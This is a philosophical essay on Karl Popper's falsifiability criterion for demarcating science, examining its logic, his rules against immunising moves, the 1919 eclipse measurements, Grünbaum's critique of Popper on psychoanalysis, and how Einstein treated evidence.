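# Falsifiability as the Mark of Science: Popper's Criterion and How It Fares

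## What Popper proposed

A theory is falsifiable if at least one possible observation would contradict it. The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) made this property the mark of empirical science. He did so first in *Logik der Forschung* (1934, published in English in 1959 as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*) and then in lectures, replies and prefaces over the next half-century. Philosophers call a rule for telling science from non-science a demarcation criterion, and many of the later proposals began as repairs to Popper's or attacks on it.

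The criterion raises two questions. Must everything scientific be falsifiable, and is everything falsifiable scientific? Much of the disagreement over these questions is about what Popper meant by "falsifiable" and what kind of thing he was calling scientific.

### Induction and demarcation

Popper's argument for the criterion begins with the problem of induction. An inference is inductive if it moves from reports of single cases to a general claim, such as from sightings of white swans to "all swans are white". David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no such inference is logically valid, since the next swan may be black however many white ones came before it. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of the 1934 book, Popper agreed and added that no further premise solves the problem. One candidate is a principle of induction, a general statement that licenses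 the step from observed cases to unobserved ones. If this principle were a truth of logic, inductive inferences would be deductions and there would have been no problem. It must therefore be a universal statement about the world. If we know it from experience, we reached it by an inductive inference, which needs a higher principle to license it, and so on without end. Popper thought that appealing to probability does not help, because the claim that a thousand white swans make the generalisation probable also relies on a principle, and the regress starts again.

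The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* notes that Popper went further than Hume and denied that scientists use induction at all. Few philosophers have fully accepted this view.

According to the usual view, the inductive method separates physics from speculation, so rejecting induction seems to remove the barrier between them. Popper considered this the most serious objection he faced. He replied that induction had never supplied a usable barrier, so anyone who wants one has to look elsewhere. He called the search for one the problem of demarcation and thought it more fundamental than the problem of induction.

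Popper recalled meeting the problems in the opposite order. In *Science* (1957), a lecture he gave in Cambridge in 1953, he dates his interest in demarcation to 1919. That year he compared Einstein's theory of gravitation, which observations of an eclipse could have refuted, with the psychologies of Freud and Adler, which seemed to fit any behaviour. He took up induction in 1923 and needed about five more years to see how closely the two problems were connected.

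### A line inside meaningful language

The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists around Moritz Schlick, already had a test for separating science from metaphysics. They held that a statement has meaning only if observation could in principle verify it, and that metaphysical claims are nonsense because they fail this test.

Popper objected that the laws of nature also fail the Circle's test. A law covers unlimited cases, so no list of observations can establish it, and the test excludes physics along with metaphysics. Schlick had more or less accepted this consequence. He held that laws are not genuine statements but instructions for forming statements, an idea he attributed to Ludwig Wittgenstein. Popper thought that any position that implies this about Newton's laws refutes itself.

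Popper insisted that his criterion "draws a line inside meaningful language, not around it". Members of the Circle nevertheless read him as offering a new test of meaning, and he complained about it for decades. The complaint is fair, because falsifiability would be a hopeless test of meaning. "All swans are white" is falsifiable, but its denial, "somewhere there is a swan that is not white", is not, because no report about a particular bird in a particular place contradicts it. A test of meaning based on falsifiability would therefore make the denial of a meaningful sentence meaningless. Popper's criterion instead sorts meaningful sentences into two groups, with only the odd result that a statement and its denial can fall into different groups.

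Popper thought metaphysics could be both meaningful and useful. Atomism, for example, helped physics develop, though it was speculation for two thousand years before anyone could test it. Popper doubted that discovery was possible without faith in such hazy, untestable ideas. He later used the term "metaphysical research programme" for an untestable or barely testable framework that guides testable research.

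Popper also differed from the Circle in offering his criterion as a proposal for a convention, whereas its members took themselves to be discovering where the boundary lies. He admitted that value judgments had guided him to it, and said that the only rational way to argue for it was to show how much it clears up. In the introduction he wrote in 1982 for *Realism and the Aim of Science* (1983), he denied that the history of science could refute his methodology, although he then listed well over a dozen refutations from the history of physics that he thought it illuminated. The philosopher Howard Sankey finds this position unstable because Popper's rules are conventions yet are meant to bind scientists, who were practising science before he proposed any rules, and because it is unclear what makes the choice of scientific aims behind them rational. Critics can still argue against the proposal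 on Popper's own terms. He addressed it to people who prize logical rigour and freedom from dogma, so it counts against the proposal if it sorts well-known cases in a way that those people cannot accept.

### One black swan

The criterion rests on a point of elementary logic. Write the law "all swans are white" as

∀x (Sx → Wx),

that is, for anything whatever, if it is a swan then it is white. One report of a swan *a* that is not white, Sa ∧ ¬Wa, contradicts the law, and from the report anyone can deduce that the law is false. A million reports of white swans entail neither the law nor anything about the next swan. The rule of inference at work is *modus tollens*: if a theory together with the circumstances of the case implies a prediction, and the circumstances hold but the prediction is false, then the theory is false. Popper called this the only strictly deductive inference that runs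 from single cases towards general claims. It lets observation bear on theories without any help from induction.

An obvious objection is that observers make mistakes, so refutation is no more certain than proof. The black swan may have been a dirty white one, or a goose. In *Science* Popper answered that this confuses two levels. He accepted that any observation report is open to doubt. But someone who accepts the report of a black swan must give up the law that all swans are white, while someone who accepts every report of a white swan can still reject it. This is a good answer, but it shows only that the law is false if the report is true, and leaves open which reports to accept.

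Popper built his definitions on this asymmetry. A *basic statement* reports that an observable event occurs at a given place and time. It has the form "There is an X at Y", and different observers must be able to check it. Popper gave the example that a black swan stood in front of the statue of Empress Elizabeth in the Volksgarten in Vienna on 16 May 1934, between ten and eleven in the morning. This report is false, but it is still a basic statement, because the class contains every conceivable report of this kind, true or false, including pairs that contradict each other.

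The basic statements that a theory rules out are its *potential falsifiers*, and a theory is *falsifiable* if it has at least one. "It will rain here tomorrow" has many potential falsifiers, while "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" has none. "All human actions are selfish", as people commonly use it, also has none, because its defender can suppose a hidden selfish motive behind any act of sacrifice.

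Popper's *Falsifiability*, the fourth chapter of the 1934 book, explains why he did not adopt a simpler definition, such as "a theory is empirical if observable predictions follow from it". Nothing observable follows from a law without a statement of the circumstances, but once such statements are allowed as premises, even empty claims yield conclusions. From "every occurrence has a cause" and "a catastrophe is occurring here" it follows that this catastrophe has a cause. That conclusion goes beyond the second statement, but it does not expose the first to refutation. The definition by potential falsifiers excludes such cases. It also requires that a theory permit some basic statements, because otherwise a self-contradictory theory, which rules out everything, would qualify as empirical to the highest degree.

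Popper required more than a contradiction before calling a theory *falsified*. Investigators must have accepted a basic statement that conflicts with the theory, and the conflict must come from an effect that others can reproduce, not from a few stray reports. For example, establishing that a family of white ravens lives in the New York zoo would falsify "all ravens are black", since anyone can go and look. A falsified theory remains scientific for Popper, as Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom does even though it is wrong. A theory can also be falsifiable when there is no evidence against it. Physicists since Loránd Eötvös have tried and failed to find a body whose inertial and gravitational masses differ, but the claim that the two are always equal is falsifiable because it is easy to describe what finding such a body would be like.

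Popper also warned against taking "falsifiable" to mean "can be conclusively proved false". He held that no scientific theory is falsifiable in that sense. His example was J. J. Thomson's model of the atom, in which the positive charge is spread throughout the atom. Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden fired alpha particles at thin gold leaf, and about one in twenty thousand bounced back. Ernest Rutherford compared this to a fifteen-inch shell bouncing off tissue paper. Popper pointed out that such a rebound is not logically impossible, so the result did not strictly refute Thomson's model. Rutherford nevertheless proposed to regard the model as falsified, and replaced it with one in which the atom has a nucleus.

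Under this definition a theory is either falsifiable or not, but falsifiable theories can differ in their *degree of testability*, which is how much they forbid and so how exposed they are to refutation. "All swans are white" forbids more than "all European swans are white", because every bird that would refute the narrower claim would also refute the wider one, while a black swan in Australia would refute only the wider one. Counting potential falsifiers would not show this difference, because a law forbids a type of event at every place and time, so any falsifiable law has an unlimited number of them. The comparison is clear only when one theory's potential falsifiers include all of the other's. Popper thought that a law tells us about the world by excluding events ("the more they prohibit the more they say"), so he considered the more testable theory better, other things being equal.

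Popper called a theory *corroborated* if it had survived serious attempts to refute it. He chose the word to distinguish it from "confirmed". Confirmations are easy to find for anyone who looks for them, and he thought they count only when the prediction was risky, meaning that people would have expected a different result without the theory. Even then, corroboration only describes how a theory has done in past tests. Popper denied that it makes the theory true or even probable. Readers who want a reason to board an aeroplane designed on corroborated principles tend to find this hard to accept, but the demarcation criterion does not depend on it.

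### Rules of conduct

The criterion so far is purely logical, and Popper was persuaded early, partly by critics he imagined, that logic would not be enough. Conventionalists, among whom he counted Henri Poincaré, Pierre Duhem and Hugo Dingler, treated the laws of physics as something close to definitions. A strict conventionalist would make melting at about 335 °C, the figure Popper's chapter gives, part of what "lead" means. A metal that is like lead in every other way but melts at a different temperature is then not lead, so no experiment can refute the statement that lead melts at 335 °C. Someone who is shown a black swan and declares that whiteness is essential to swans protects the claim that all swans are white in the same way.

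Popper's imaginary conventionalist concludes that one cannot divide theories into falsifiable and unfalsifiable ones, because a determined defender can protect any theory. The four main ways to do so are to add an ad hoc assumption, adjust a definition, question the experimenter's competence or honesty, or question the theoretician's cleverness and promise that the right derivation will turn up. Popper found this objection unanswerable. In *Falsifiability* he concedes that the logical form of a system does not show whether it is a refutable theory or a set of disguised definitions, and that one can ask the question "only with reference to the methods applied" to it. He therefore proposed that we decide not to save a theory by such means. He called them "conventionalist stratagems"; a plainer name is *immunising moves*, changes made only to save a theory from a failed test.

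Popper proposed a rule against each stratagem. An *auxiliary hypothesis* is a further assumption needed to draw a prediction from a theory, such as an assumption about how an instrument works, and scientists often answer a failed prediction by revising one. Popper allowed this only if the new assumption makes the whole system more testable than before. He also allowed changes of definition, but whoever makes one has built a new system and must test it afresh. Investigators should accept a repeatable experiment or answer it with a counter-experiment, not by disparaging the experimenter. They may ignore promises of future derivations. Mapping Ignorance's *Karl Popper’s ‘constitution of science’ (1)* (2019), which follows a list drawn up by the philosopher Ian Jarvie, places all of these under a "supreme rule" that no other rule may protect any scientific statement against falsification.

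Popper's own example of a bad auxiliary hypothesis shows how hard his rule about them is to apply. After Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the earth's motion through the ether, George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz suggested that bodies shrink slightly in their direction of travel. Popper wrote in 1934 that this hypothesis had no falsifiable consequences and merely restored agreement with experiment. Adolf Grünbaum later showed that it did have falsifiable consequences, and Popper admitted the error in a footnote, adding that the hypothesis was still less testable than special relativity and could illustrate "degrees of adhocness". If immunising a theory against refutation is a matter of degree, then the part of Popper's criterion that concerns conduct can be used to grade theories and their defenders, but it will not always separate science from non-science.

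Every test also rests on a decision. Basic statements are themselves open to test, and according to Popper the testing stops when investigators agree to accept a statement for the time being, much as a jury agrees on a verdict that a later court may quash. Perception prompts them to accept the statement but cannot justify it. Thornton (2007), in *Popper, Basic Statements and the Quine-Duhem Thesis*, argues that this makes Popper a conventionalist in spite of himself, and that consistency should have led him to W. V. Quine's holism, the view that a failed test bears on a whole body of belief and never on one theory alone. The charge has some force. Popper can reply that his scientists agree only about particular events and leave the laws open to refutation, whereas conventionalists settle the laws themselves by agreement. But he cannot say that nature alone refutes a theory, because refutation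 also requires people to accept a report they could have gone on doubting.

### Necessary, sufficient, and for what

Falsifiability is *necessary* for being scientific if nothing counts as science without it. A critic can refute that claim with one clear example of science that no possible observation could contradict. Falsifiability is *sufficient* if everything that has it counts as science, and a critic can refute that claim with one falsifiable thing that is clearly not science. The usual example is "The world will end tomorrow," which is falsifiable because we could observe that the world still exists the day after. Evidence against one claim does not refute the other, though the philosopher Larry Laudan later insisted that a proper criterion supply both kinds of condition.

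Neither claim is definite until we say what the criterion sorts. A *pseudoscience* is, roughly, a doctrine or practice that people present as science although it doesn't qualify as science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008) lists things that philosophers have called pseudoscientific, from single claims to research programmes and persons, and leaves open whether any of these levels is basic. Four candidates matter for Popper's criterion: a statement, a theory, the conduct of researchers and a whole field.

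The logical half of the criterion works most cleanly for single statements. It is harder to apply to a theory, which is a system of statements, because a system can be falsifiable as a whole and still contain parts that add nothing to its falsifiability. If we add "the Absolute is perfect" to Newton's laws, the conjunction is exactly as falsifiable as the laws alone. Popper acknowledged that Newton's theory contained metaphysical elements and said that no hard and fast rule would remove them, though one can drop an untestable part once one has managed to separate it.

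The logical form of a claim doesn't determine whether a researcher's conduct is scientific. The encyclopedia describes two imaginary biochemists. One misreads a single experiment as showing that a certain protein has a role in muscle contraction. The other runs many sloppy experiments and interprets every one as support for such a role. Their claims are equally falsifiable, but most people would call the first case error and the second pseudoscience because of what the two biochemists do.

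Finally, a field contains many theories and many people. Tom Settle, whom the encyclopedia cites, argued in 1971 that criticism built into institutions distinguishes science, and that not every scientist needs to be critically minded. If he is right, we could know that every theory in a field is falsifiable, and that some of its members dodge refutations, and still not know whether the field is a science.

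### What Popper claimed

In his published work, Popper nearly always referred to statements and systems of statements. His wording varied on whether falsifiability was enough to make them scientific.

In the 1934 chapter that introduces the criterion, Popper says he will admit a system as scientific "only if" experience can test it, which makes testability a necessary condition. But he also called it a criterion of demarcation, and separating science from everything else requires a sufficient condition too. Both ideas appear on one page of his 1953 lecture. He describes his problem as "drawing a line (as well as this can be done)" between the statements of empirical science and all others, but his solution, that statements "must be capable of conflicting" with conceivable observations to rank as scientific, gives only a necessary condition. In the same lecture, he says that rescuing a refuted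 theory by an ad hoc change destroys its scientific status "or at least" lowers it, which suggests that the status comes in degrees.

Replying to critics in 1974, Popper emphasized the conduct of scientists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes him as saying that what marks off empirical science is the boldness of making testable predictions "together with the readiness to look for tests and refutations". His plainest statement of the criterion is in the introduction of 1982, where he wrote that a statement belongs to the empirical sciences "if and only if it is falsifiable", which makes falsifiability both necessary and sufficient. He added that falsifiability in this sense is "a purely logical affair", with no bearing on whether anyone would accept a given result as a refutation, and he repeated the point in 1989. But two pages after the "if and only if" statement,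 he returned to conduct. To deal with someone who refuses to call a black bird a swan, he said, we can demand that anyone who advocates a theory as scientific specify the conditions under which he would give it up.

Readers disagree about whether falsifiability is enough to make a claim scientific. In *What does Popper's falsifiability criterion achieve?*, on a blog kept by admirers of Popper, Matt posted a comment by Michael Kennedy, who holds that falsifiability is necessary but not sufficient. Kennedy says that if it marked the boundary of science, any old prophecy would be science, and he thinks Popper's talk of drawing a line overstated what Popper meant. Lee Kelly replied that the criterion does let in silly and false claims, "but so what?" For Kelly, the criterion classifies statements, while Popper's other rules address whether someone is doing good science. Kelly wants to be able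 to call a theory both bad and scientific. Similarly, Mapping Ignorance's *Karl Popper's 'constitution of science' (2)* asks whether someone who breaks Popper's rules of conduct is a bad scientist or not a scientist at all. It finds the second, all-or-nothing reading closer to the 1934 book, even though people can plainly follow such rules to varying degrees.

Kelly's reading fits the 1982 text better, because "if and only if" leaves little room for another. But if "belongs to the empirical sciences" means only "is open to refutation by observation", the prophecy about tomorrow is no counterexample, and the sufficiency claim is nearly a definition. Kennedy is asking about the honorific sense of the word, in which calling a claim scientific gives people some reason to take it seriously, and in that sense the biconditional is very hard to believe. Part of the trouble may be that Popper's target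 changed. According to the encyclopedia entry on pseudoscience, his texts of 1933 and 1934 set science against metaphysics, logic and mathematics and do not mention pseudoscience, which first appears in the lecture printed in 1957. Unlike metaphysics, pseudoscience depends on people claiming a scientific standing that their statements lack.

Popper's logical criterion and his rule of conduct conflict in his remarks on Marxism. In 1974 he wrote that Marx's theory had once been scientific, that its followers broke the rule requiring them to accept falsification when its predictions failed, and that since then it could be described only as non-science. This looks wrong by his 1982 wording, because Marx's predictions still have potential falsifiers, so the theory should remain scientific but false, like Bohr's model of the atom. The 1934 chapter partly resolves the conflict by treating a reinterpreted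 theory as a new system. If the new system forbids nothing, it fails on logic alone, while the old one keeps its status. But this does not cover followers who leave the theory unchanged and refuse to count the evidence against it. Their theory is still falsifiable, so they can be faulted only under the rule of conduct.

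## Einstein's eclipse prediction and Freud's psychoanalysis

Popper turned seventeen in 1919 in Vienna, soon after the Austrian empire had collapsed and a revolution had followed. The students he knew were arguing about four theories: Einstein's relativity, Marx's theory of history, Freud's psychoanalysis, and Alfred Adler's "individual psychology", which traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority. The last three bothered Popper because their admirers found confirmations wherever they looked. His unease cannot have been simply that he thought them false, since he recalls in *Science* that few of the students believed Einstein's theory was true.

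Popper had worked with Adler in clinics for working-class children, and he once told him about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory. Adler explained it at once in terms of inferiority feelings, without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that this new case had presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold. He suspected that Adler had used the theory to interpret all the earlier cases too, and had then counted each of them as evidence for it.

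Einstein, by contrast, had made a prediction that a few photographs could contradict.

### What the photographs showed

According to general relativity, starlight bends as it passes the sun, so stars close to the sun in the sky appear slightly further from it than they otherwise would. Astronomers can see such stars only during a total eclipse. They photograph the stars during the eclipse and again at night some months earlier or later, then compare the positions. The theory predicts a shift of 1.75 arcseconds for a star at the edge of the sun, and less for stars further out. An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree, and on the photographic plates the shifts came to a few hundredths of a millimetre at most.

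Dyson, Eddington and Davidson (1920), in *A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field*, listed two alternatives to Einstein's prediction. If light has weight but Newton's law of gravity is correct, the shift is half what Einstein predicted, or 0.87 arcseconds. If gravity does not affect light, there is no shift.

Two British expeditions observed the eclipse of 29 May 1919. Andrew Crommelin and Charles Davidson went to Sobral in north-eastern Brazil with an astrographic telescope, a type used for mapping stars, and a smaller auxiliary telescope with a 4-inch lens. Arthur Eddington and Edwin Cottingham took another astrographic telescope to Principe, an island off West Africa, where cloud spoiled all but two of their sixteen photographic plates. The table below gives the shift at the sun's edge in arcseconds. Dyson and his co-authors stated "probable errors",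 ranges with an even chance of containing the true value. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020), in *The 1919 Eclipse Results that Verified General Relativity and Their Later Detractors*, converted these to the larger standard deviations that scientists now use, and the table gives the converted errors. The last column comes from Crispino and Kennefick (2019), in *100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity*.

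| Telescope | Result in 1919 | Remeasured in 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch | 1.98 ± 0.18 | 1.90 ± 0.11 |
| Principe, astrographic | 1.61 ± 0.45 | plates lost |
| Sobral, astrographic | 0.93 or 1.52 | 1.55 ± 0.34 |

The large telescope at Sobral gave 0.93, which is close to Newton's value. It had gone out of focus during the eclipse and blurred the stars. The observers thought the sun had heated the mirror that fed light into it, and by July, with the same settings, the focus had returned. The heat might also have changed the magnification, which would move star images towards or away from the centre of the plate and so affect the measured deflection. The astronomers got 0.93 when they worked out the magnification from the blurred plates themselves, and 1.52 when they assumed that it had changed only by the small amount that known atmospheric and motion effects would produce. Dyson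 and colleagues printed both figures and gave these plates little weight.

This looks like the kind of rescue that Popper's rules prohibit, since the astronomers discounted the one instrument whose results disagreed with the theory. The philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour argued in 1980 that the discounted plates were about as good as those from Principe, and that Eddington's bias towards Einstein had decided the matter. Many later writers repeated the charge, and some accused Eddington of dishonesty.

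Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody reanalysed the 1919 measurements and traced the charge to a statistical mistake. Earman and Glymour had compared the scatter among the large Sobral telescope's results, 0.48 arcseconds, with the full uncertainty of the Principe result, 0.45. The scatter at Principe was only 0.22. Scatter also leaves out any distortion that affected all the Sobral plates in the same way, which was what the observers feared. Earman and Glymour guessed that combining the data from all three instruments would give a value between Newton's and Einstein's, but Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody did the calculation and found that every standard weighting gave a value slightly above Einstein's.

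The history is also evidence against the charge. Crispino and Kennefick note that Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, made the decision in consultation with Davidson, and that Dyson did not share Eddington's enthusiasm for the theory. Davidson had distrusted the telescope from the start. It was "doubtful whether much can be got from these plates", according to a note written at Sobral at three in the morning after the eclipse. Nobody had yet measured the plates, so nobody knew which theory they would support. I think this is enough to distinguish the decision from an immunising move. The 1979 remeasurement, which came out near the higher of the two original figures, also supports the decision.

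The evidence was still weaker than the headlines suggested. The Principe result was only 1.6 standard deviations from Newton's value, so it hardly rules that value out. Most of the evidence for Einstein's value over Newton's came from the 4-inch telescope at Sobral, whose result was 1.3 standard deviations from Einstein's value and more than six from Newton's. Astronomers who observed the next suitable eclipse, in Australia in 1922, measured deflections of 1.6 and 1.8 arcseconds.

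Popper's argument does not depend on the quality of the plates. In *Science* he allows that the instruments of the time may not have given complete assurance, but says the theory was still falsifiable because a refutation was clearly possible. He exaggerated the risk, however. He wrote that Einstein's theory was incompatible with results that everybody before Einstein would have expected, but conceded in a footnote that classical physics yields about half the effect if light consists of projectiles. Someone who accepted that version of classical physics would already have expected some bending, so for them Einstein's prediction was risky because it was about twice as large.

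### The drowning child

Popper illustrated the contrast with two imaginary men, one who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. In Freud's terms, the first man suffers from repression, perhaps of some part of his Oedipus complex, while the second has achieved sublimation, the redirection of a drive towards an admirable end. In Adler's terms, both men feel inferior and need to prove their daring, the first by committing a crime and the second by attempting a rescue. Popper could not think of any behaviour that either theory would fail to explain. He came to see this as a weakness of the theories, though their admirers considered it their great strength.

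The example shows less than Popper wanted, because the two men are different people and any theory may allow different people to act differently. Newton's theory allows one comet to return and another to leave the solar system for good, depending on their speeds. It is testable because astronomers can measure a comet's speed first and then work out what the comet must do. Freud's theory would be testable in the same way if an analyst could find out whether a man was repressed or had sublimated his drives *before* he reached the water, and would then have to rule out one of the two actions. If the analyst can only infer repression from the drowning and sublimation from the rescue, the explanation rules out neither action. Popper assumed that analysts could only make such inferences afterward, but two explanations invented after the fact do not establish this.

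Popper distinguished Marxism from the theories of Freud and Adler. In his view, Marxism had been a scientific theory, which its followers rescued after its predictions failed, including the prediction that the revolution would happen first in the most industrially advanced countries. Freud's and Adler's theories were "simply non-testable" from the beginning, but he did not think this made them worthless. He expected much of what Freud and Adler had noticed to play a part one day in a testable psychology, and he compared their theories to the myths from which, he thought, nearly all scientific theories grow.

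### Grünbaum's reply

Adolf Grünbaum, the philosopher who had corrected Popper about the FitzGerald-Lorentz contraction hypothesis, began publishing on psychoanalysis in 1976 and set out his full case in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984). Von Eckardt's *Adolf Grünbaum* (1983) divides his position into two parts. Grünbaum thought that we should judge psychoanalysis as an empirical science, because Freud presented it as one and nobody has given a good reason to treat it otherwise. He also thought that it does badly by that standard. He therefore agreed with Popper that the evidence for Freud's theory was poor, but he thought the theory was testable.

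Grünbaum objected that Popper had concluded that no behaviour could contradict Freud because Popper could not think of any. His standard counterexample is Freud's account of paranoia, which holds that delusions of persecution come from repressed homosexual wishes. On this account, a man who cannot admit that he loves another man turns the love into hatred, then attributes the hatred to the other man and feels persecuted by him. If paranoia cannot arise without this repression, anything that reduces the repression should reduce paranoia. Grünbaum reasoned that social disapproval is a major cause of the repression, so paranoia should become rarer where disapproval of homosexuality declines. Psychiatrists could check this by comparing rates of illness, without psychoanalysing anyone. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he cited this test against critics who said that he had considered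 only evidence from the consulting room.

In a footnote to *Science*, Popper had asked what a patient could say or do that would refute psychoanalysis itself and not just one diagnosis, and whether analysts had ever agreed on an answer. Grünbaum could point to a 1915 paper by Freud whose title describes a case of paranoia "running counter to the psycho-analytic theory of the disease". A young woman had begun an affair with a male colleague and accused him of having the two of them secretly photographed. Her persecutor was a man, so the homosexual wish that the theory requires seemed to be missing. Freud recognised that either the theory was wrong or the woman was not paranoid. At a second interview she added that she had earlier suspected the man of revealing the affair to her elderly female supervisor, who reminded her of her mother. Freud concluded that the original persecutor was a woman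 and that his theory had survived.

This does answer Popper's question, because Freud said in print what would contradict him. But the contradiction disappeared after one more conversation, and an analyst can usually find an older woman in a patient's life without much effort. Larsson (2024) thinks Freud probably made the case up. He notes that in another paper Freud had presented himself as one of his own patients, as psychoanalysts acknowledged in the 1950s. If Larsson is right, the 1915 paper doesn't show that Freud was open to evidence. It would still answer Popper's question, though, since a potential falsifier need not be true.

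Grünbaum also cited occasions when Freud changed his mind. In 1896 Freud maintained that hysteria always originates in childhood sexual abuse. By the autumn of 1897 he had privately given this up, in part because he could not successfully complete the treatments based on it. Freud had also said that dreams fulfil wishes. Much later he conceded that the nightmares of traumatised soldiers, who relive the same terrifying event night after night, do not appear to do so, and he decided that a dream is an *attempt* to fulfil a wish. The 1897 example is the better one, because Freud abandoned a claim that had turned out badly. His new claim about dreams was a weaker version of the old one that allows for failures, and Popper would say that it forbids less.

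Grünbaum's most elaborate argument concerns suggestion. Popper's footnote also asks how far an analyst's expectations influence what patients report. He called the influence of a prediction on the event it predicts the "Oedipus effect", because an oracle's prophecy set in motion the events that led Oedipus to kill his father, and he remarked that analysts seemed uninterested in it. Grünbaum replied that Freud had seen the difficulty clearly and had tried to meet it in a lecture of 1917. He reconstructed Freud's reasoning as follows:

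1. Only psychoanalysis can give a patient correct insight into the unconscious causes of a neurosis.
2. Without that insight, no patient recovers for good.
3. Some patients of psychoanalysts do recover for good.
4. So the insight those patients gained in analysis was correct.

Grünbaum called this the Tally Argument, after Freud's remark that treatment succeeds only if what the analyst tells the patient tallies with something real in the patient. If its premises were true, the argument would be a good answer to the worry about suggestion, because false ideas planted by the analyst could not have cured anybody. But the first two premises together rule out something anyone can observe, a lasting recovery without psychoanalysis. Neurotic patients do recover under other therapies, and some with no treatment at all. By 1926 Freud had conceded that analysis usually only speeds up a recovery that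 could have happened on its own in favourable circumstances. Grünbaum concluded that the argument fails, and that without it Freud had no defence against the suspicion that his patients were repeating his own ideas to him.

On this account, psychoanalysis is in doubt because observations contradicted one of the main claims supporting it. That could not have happened if Freud's claims were all untestable. In an interview with Simply Charly, Grünbaum said he had avoided calling Freud's work pseudoscience for this sort of reason.

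### Popper's answer

Popper did not withdraw the charge. *The Degeneration of Popper's Theory of Demarcation*, a later article by Grünbaum, quotes Popper's 1974 statement that Freud's theory "simply does not have potential falsifiers". Popper explained there that the theory does not rule out any physically possible action by anyone, whatever the circumstances. He replied to Grünbaum in 1986 with a two-page comment in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, "Predicting overt behavior versus predicting hidden states".

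It is reasonable to distinguish Einstein's eclipse prediction from Freud's psychoanalysis. Freud's claim that every paranoiac has repressed homosexual wishes is about a hidden state. A paranoid man who has never shown any sexual interest in other men does not contradict it, because a repressed wish does not show. A paranoid man who is openly homosexual seems to have nothing left to repress, but an analyst can say that he is still repressing part of his desire. As long as only an analyst can say whether the hidden state is present, no behaviour by a single patient will refute the claim.

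The distinction works less well against Grünbaum's other examples. His test of the paranoia theory compares public attitudes with rates of illness, both of which can be observed. Popper could object that the prediction needs an auxiliary hypothesis, that people repress less when society disapproves less, which a Freudian could give up while keeping the theory. But Einstein's prediction also needed auxiliary hypotheses, about mirrors and magnification, and Popper did not think that they made relativity untestable. The premises of the Tally Argument are even harder for him to dismiss, because doctors can observe whether patients recover without analysis. He might say that these premises are about therapy and are not part of Freud's theory of the mind, and Freud did weaken his claims for the therapy while keeping the theory. But this defence leaves analysts without the argument that was supposed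 to make their clinical observations count as evidence.

I think Grünbaum is right on this point. Popper said that no conceivable human behaviour could contradict psychoanalysis, so one clear exception is enough to refute him. Parts of Freud's theory may still be untestable. It is hard to think of an observation that would count against the division of the mind into ego, id and super-ego, which Popper compared to Homer's stories about Olympus.

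### The theory or its defenders

Other critics had noticed that "unfalsifiable" covered two complaints. Von Eckardt reports that the philosopher Michael Martin separated them in 1964. One is that a theory's advocates are unwilling to say what would count against it, or to accept such evidence when it is found. The other is that the theory is too unclear for anyone to tell what it implies about observable events.

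Ernest Nagel argued in 1959 that logic alone should settle whether a prediction follows from a theory, before anyone looks at the evidence, and that at least some of the theory's terms must have a definite connection with things people can observe. He found Freud's language so loose and metaphorical that one could rarely tell whether the theory implied a given consequence or merely suggested it. This is a better argument than the one about the drowning child. It is also a problem for Grünbaum, because a Freudian can always reply that Grünbaum has misread the theory. But it applies to some of Freud's claims more than to others. Freud understood his account of paranoia well enough to admit that the young woman's story seemed to contradict it.

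Frank Cioffi blamed Freud's conduct. In 1970 he argued that a scientific claim must have possible refutations, and that its proponents must also proceed in a way designed to find out whether any of them are actual. He called an enterprise pseudoscientific if it involves the "habitual and willful" use of defective procedures, and he counted refined self-deception as willful. He accused Freud of stating hypotheses in a narrow sense before the evidence was in and in a broader, hazier sense afterwards. Freud also welcomed evidence from many sources, such as the observation of children, until it went against him, and then insisted that only material from analytic sessions, interpreted by a trained analyst, was reliable.

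Butterflies and Wheels' *Was Freud a Pseudoscientist?* includes an objection to the simpler idea that evading refutation makes someone a pseudoscientist. Scientists have often held on to theories against apparently contrary evidence and later turned out to be right. The more serious accusation against Freud is that he reported confirmations he must have known he did not have. According to the essay, one of the anecdotes Popper told to support his criterion supports a different criterion instead. That would be a fair comment on the story about Adler, who did not evade a refutation in it but claimed the support of a thousand cases, none of which had been a test.

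If the main fault was how Freud and his followers treated evidence, then Popper was wrong to put psychoanalysis in a different class from Marxism. Both made testable claims, and the critics' best complaint against each is about how its supporters responded when evidence went against those claims. By Popper's purely logical standard of 1982, Freud's claims about paranoia and recovery are scientific, even if Cioffi is right about everything Freud did.

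### How Einstein treated evidence

The comparison with Einstein is also less clear when it concerns how he worked. In *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, the philosopher of science John Norton accepts that Einstein's three predictions of 1916, about starlight, the orbit of Mercury and the reddening of light from the sun, fit Popper's model well. But he denies that Einstein generally worked this way.

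In 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated what an early version of the theory implied for Mercury. The planet's closest point to the sun was advancing by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory could explain, and this version accounted for only 18 of them. Einstein is not known to have criticised the theory for this. He kept it for two more years, until its other failures had accumulated, and then celebrated when its successor gave the full 43. In his defence, Newton's theory explained none of the extra motion, so the result did not favour it, but Einstein plainly did not treat a failed prediction as a reason to drop his theory.

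Einstein was equally stubborn in 1925, when the American physicist Dayton Miller reported detecting the earth's motion through the ether, contrary to special relativity. Popper told an interviewer that Einstein had at once declared that he would give up the theory if the results held up. Einstein did say in print that relativity could not survive if others confirmed Miller's results. But as Norton points out, he immediately added that there was practically no chance that Miller was right, gave technical reasons, and offered to bet on it. This is consistent with Popper's rules, since Einstein named the result that would refute his theory and disputed the experiment itself. Still, he does not seem to have been trying to refute his own theory. In 1952 he told the physicist Max Born that his equations would be convincing even if none of the three famous effects had been observed.

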